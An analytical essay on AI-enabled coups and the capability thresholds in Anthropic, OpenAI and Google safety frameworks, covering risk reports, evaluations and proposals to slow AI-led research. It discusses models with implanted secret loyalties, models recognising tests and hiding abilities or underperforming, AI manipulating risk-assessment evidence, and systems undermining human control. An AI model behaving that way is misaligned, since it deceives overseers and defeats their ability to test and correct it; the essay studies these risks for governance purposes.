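Some people might keep control of AI and use it to dominate everyone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak plans or stop working. A leader with AI soldiers and administrators would not need to persuade people to cooperate.

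They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state or a company's leader could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Somebody inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which they might pass on when they helped to build later models or military systems.
- A small group could have exclusive access to much better AI than anyone else, and use it to plan a coup or develop new weapons.

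For most people, a coup carried out with AI could be much like an AI takeover, since only the people behind the coup would control the tools. The usual argument about AI takeover assumes that the AI's goals conflict with its owner's, but a coup doesn't require that. In fact, making AI more obedient could make a coup easier, unless the AI also refused to help anyone break the law.

Chatbots are a small example of how a few people can influence a tool that millions use. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. People noticed at once because the insertions were so clumsy. Velez and colleagues built a much subtler chatbot, which had little effect on opinion. They think outsiders could detect this kind of persuasion by regularly asking chatbots the same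 questions. A secret loyalty would be harder to find if it affected the model's behavior only in rare circumstances, such as during a coup.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, training them to refuse to help with coups and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also want to avoid concentrating control of AI among a few people or organizations. But they acknowledge that their approach conflicts with precautions against an uncontrollable AI. Keeping the strongest systems in one or two secure laboratories would make it harder for a dangerous AI to spread, but it would also give whoever ran those laboratories an enormous advantage over everyone else.

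## Which capability thresholds are tested, and what do the tests show?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer has said in advance that it will add safeguards or stop work. Thresholds are meant to get people to decide what to do about a dangerous ability before a model has it, when they have less money at stake. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of this kind that twelve companies have published.

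The companies choose the thresholds and do most of the testing themselves. Their policies have still served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

### What happens when a model crosses one

According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in its first policy, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, released in February 2026.

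Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

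Critics see this as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list in which Nathan Calvin puts the change beside Anthropic's computing deals and its heavy spending on automating research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it applies to any company at any time, so it would also excuse going ahead when the danger was obvious.

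OpenAI uses two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026, with a model close to that level, the company said it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had therefore defined the threshold in advance but not the response, although the main purpose of a threshold is to have a response ready.

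### Three frameworks compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the 2025 version that the company has been rewriting. These are the thresholds that bear most directly on building tools and using them freely:

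| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Replace all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or "double the rate of progress" | Critical: automate AI research fully, or make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, or speed up AI progress substantially |
| Weapons | Help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, or replace "scarce human expertise" in making new ones | High: help novices make known biological or chemical weapons. Critical: help experts make new ones | Help people cause mass harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
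| Computer security | No threshold | Critical: find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step" | Help attackers enough to cause severe extra harm |
| Autonomous action | "Extensive access to sensitive assets", with some capacity for independent action and subterfuge | No tracked category | Enough awareness and stealth to undermine human control |

Google's column uses the definitions introduced in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version combined misalignment and AI research into one domain and added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls this an improvement but says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

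Anthropic's phrase "double the rate of progress" is more demanding than it sounds, because it means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. The effective increase is 3 × 3, or ninefold, so two years' progress is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic adds that this isn't the same as making researchers twice as productive, because twice the input doesn't necessarily give twice the progress. The threshold also requires that much of the acceleration plausibly came from automation instead of extra staff or computers.

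The threshold for misaligned systems is different because it depends on both the systems' abilities and what people let them do. A model could cross it without becoming more capable if a company relied on it more and gave it more passwords. This makes it a better threshold than a test of ability alone for judging whether AI could dominate people.

### Where the newest models stand

Anthropic gave two answers in November 2026 about whether it had met its AI research threshold, which Zinner (2026) compares in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In the technical report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it doesn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a securities filing on 10 November, it stated that the company has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Zinner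 points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going. The policy allows for this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's own estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up was too rough to determine whether they had.

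Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

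That reassurance is fragile because a rating based on a model's inability to do serious harm no longer holds when a more capable model arrives, and Anthropic has released several since July. Safety that comes from good training or close monitoring may carry over to the next model.

The review was also, in METR's words, "relatively lightweight". Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

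Models have gone furthest past a threshold in computer security. OpenAI had rated earlier models High, then announced in its first notice about Astra that it could no longer rule out Critical. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirms the Critical rating, OpenAI's first for any model. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step help. OpenAI still released the model, with stronger safeguards.

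This rating has some independent support. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The institute still thinks the result supports OpenAI's judgement.

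Anthropic's models are also very good at finding security flaws, but its policy has no threshold for this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises the company for leaving cyber risk out of its core threat models. Because OpenAI rates this ability and Anthropic doesn't, a reader who compared only their official ratings might wrongly conclude that OpenAI's model was uniquely dangerous.

### When the test is too easy

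Once models get nearly everything right on a test, it no longer separates a model slightly above the threshold from one far above it. This has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company kept its "low" rating for this risk but was noticeably less confident in it.

Anthropic has also asked its own staff what its models can do. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Too few people had answered, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed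 if it had relied on the report alone.

Small surveys are weak evidence even when everyone agrees. If none of 15 randomly chosen researchers thinks a model could replace them, up to about 18% of the company's researchers could still think so, at 95% confidence. The sample might easily miss the few who had found the best ways of using the model.

The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for both AI research and new chemical and biological weapons. There may be good reasons for each change, but the changes make it harder to compare a rating of "low" in one report with the same rating in the next.

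### When the model knows that it is a test

A model that recognises a test could behave better than it normally would, or hide an ability that would lead to restrictions. Developers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August report that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Newer models seem to suspect very often that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure doesn't show whether the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. That is hard to find out when a model almost always suspects a test, because researchers have hardly any other cases to compare with.

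Training can cause a similar problem without any deception by the model. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that the science does not yet support talk of auditors "verifying" safety.

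AI systems may also help to write the assessment. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This could be a useful extra check, but Anthropic warns that once AI can automate research, it might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. The policy calls for very high standards of evidence at that point. Anthropic says it has now met the threshold for automated research, so the warning already applies.

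### When the real work is longer than the test

Most tests use short tasks that a computer can mark, and it is hard to infer from them how a model would do on a long project. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks. If a project consists of 40 such tasks and failing any one ruins it, the model will finish only about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰). But if the model can find and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes, it will succeed at 99% of the tasks and finish the project about 67% of the time. Testing the tasks separately might not measure this ability to find and fix mistakes. The Bun rewrite succeeded largely because other copies of Claude kept finding mistakes.

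Short tests can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. The simulated network had no defenders, which made the task easier for the models. But a tester with a limited budget might stop before finding the combination of tools and instructions with which a model performs best.

Separate tests can also miss what a model could do by combining abilities. A model that is poor at designing robots might be good enough at hacking to steal a robot company's designs. It would fail a robotics test, and a hacking test wouldn't measure what it could build with the stolen designs. Google's decision to put misalignment and AI research in one domain therefore seems sensible, since an AI that does research on AI has the best opportunity to tamper with its successors. Anthropic makes the same connection when it says that misaligned systems are most likely to be a threat inside AI companies in the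 near term.

### What the thresholds leave out

None of the three frameworks has a threshold for self-sufficient AI, or for how much of the world's mining, manufacturing or power supply AI systems control. The closest is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which covers any field where rapid progress could upset the global balance of power. Its examples are "energy, robotics, weapons development, and AI itself", but Anthropic currently tests only for automated AI research.

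Anthropic explains that AI research suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess. It also expects that automating AI research could make all the other dangers develop very quickly, which is a fair reason to test AI research first. But a model can be excellent at improving software without being able to find out why a robot's forearm keeps breaking, so the result is weak evidence of how soon AI could do without people. If progress in robotics needed its own breakthroughs, none of these tests would detect them.

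OpenAI lists autonomous replication, in which an AI copies itself and keeps itself running, as something to study, but has no formal threshold for it. An AI that could do this would still need people to maintain the computers it ran on.

Testing for self-sufficiency would require studying whole industries, as Cotra has proposed, rather than giving a model a list of tasks. Governments may be better placed to do this than AI companies because they already collect statistics on factories and employment.

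The weapons thresholds have a similar gap. They concentrate on weapons that could let a small group kill very large numbers of people. An actor trying to take control of territory would also need drones, missile defences and the factories to make them, for example, and no company has a tested threshold for designing these. So the frameworks are better suited to detecting what Kaj Sotala called a major strategic advantage than a decisive one.

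They do pay some attention to people who might misuse AI from inside a company. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that no employee, including the chief executive, be able to get around the rules on using the company's models. That would help against the secret loyalties and exclusive access that could make a coup possible. However, it is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company hasn't promised to follow if others don't.

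### Slowing down AI-led research

Most thresholds are about what one model can do. Some people now want limits on how quickly one model can lead to the next. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes American legislation with five elements:

- mandatory risk assessments
- testing and auditing by outsiders
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with no meaningful human involvement
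- government power over the pace of frontier development, including the power to block risky training.

The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that people can build it safely if they slow down enough at the most dangerous stage.

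The best reason for a wait before each new model helps build the next is that research can speed up while testing and repairs take as long as before. Suppose the first new model takes 180 days to develop and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The next four would take 135, 101, 76 and 57 days. If this continued, the total time for all future generations would approach 720 days. That can't literally happen, but it shows how little time people might have to study each model. With a 60-day wait, no more than about six generations a year could each help build the next, however fast the models worked.

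A limit of this kind also depends less on whether the model shows its full abilities in tests. Even if it deliberately underperforms, an independent evaluator with access to the company's records can check when the company started using it for research. This is why evaluators inside the companies matter to the plan.

Defining "much stronger" would be difficult. A company could release ten slightly better models instead of one big improvement and claim that none of them required a wait. OpenAI has suggested one possible measure, which would combine perplexity (how well a model predicts text) with other tests, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI also proposes a series of shared limits, with all the leading developers required to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The first check would be about how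 well people can monitor a model. OpenAI hasn't said exactly where the first limit would be or how a company would pass the check.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Ideally they would write safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. This would move the check from a model's release to its training, which makes sense if a model could cause harm inside the company before any customer used it.

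Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning after a series of incidents in 2026. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that this somewhat weakened its competitive position. These decisions suggest that companies can slow down, but each company chose when to stop and when to start again.

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He meant that an industry's leaders would shape the rules for their own benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already raised a related objection to Amodei's first essay on the subject. Karpf, by contrast, favours regulation, but doubts that it should come from the head of a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public.

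Sacks has a point about some of the plan. Risk assessments and resident evaluators have fixed costs that a large company can absorb more easily than a small one, though Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Mowshowitz reports that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would also have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems.

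The wait is harder to explain as self-interest. It would most disadvantage whichever company had the strongest model and the most to gain from using it in research, which at the moment could well be Anthropic. The company might still benefit if every company at the frontier had to wait equally long, because its rivals would find it harder to catch up. Amodei's motives don't determine whether the wait would reduce the risk. The better response to Sacks and Karpf would be to have people without a stake in the companies decide when the wait applies and how long it lasts.

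Foreign competition limits how long the wait could be. If American companies were six months ahead of developers that ignored the rule, two waits of 90 days would use up the lead. Amodei therefore also wants coordination with China on safety and continued export controls.

Congress hasn't adopted any of this. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and may pass a bill, but they could meet resistance from the White House, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Anthropic plans to publish its own policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).
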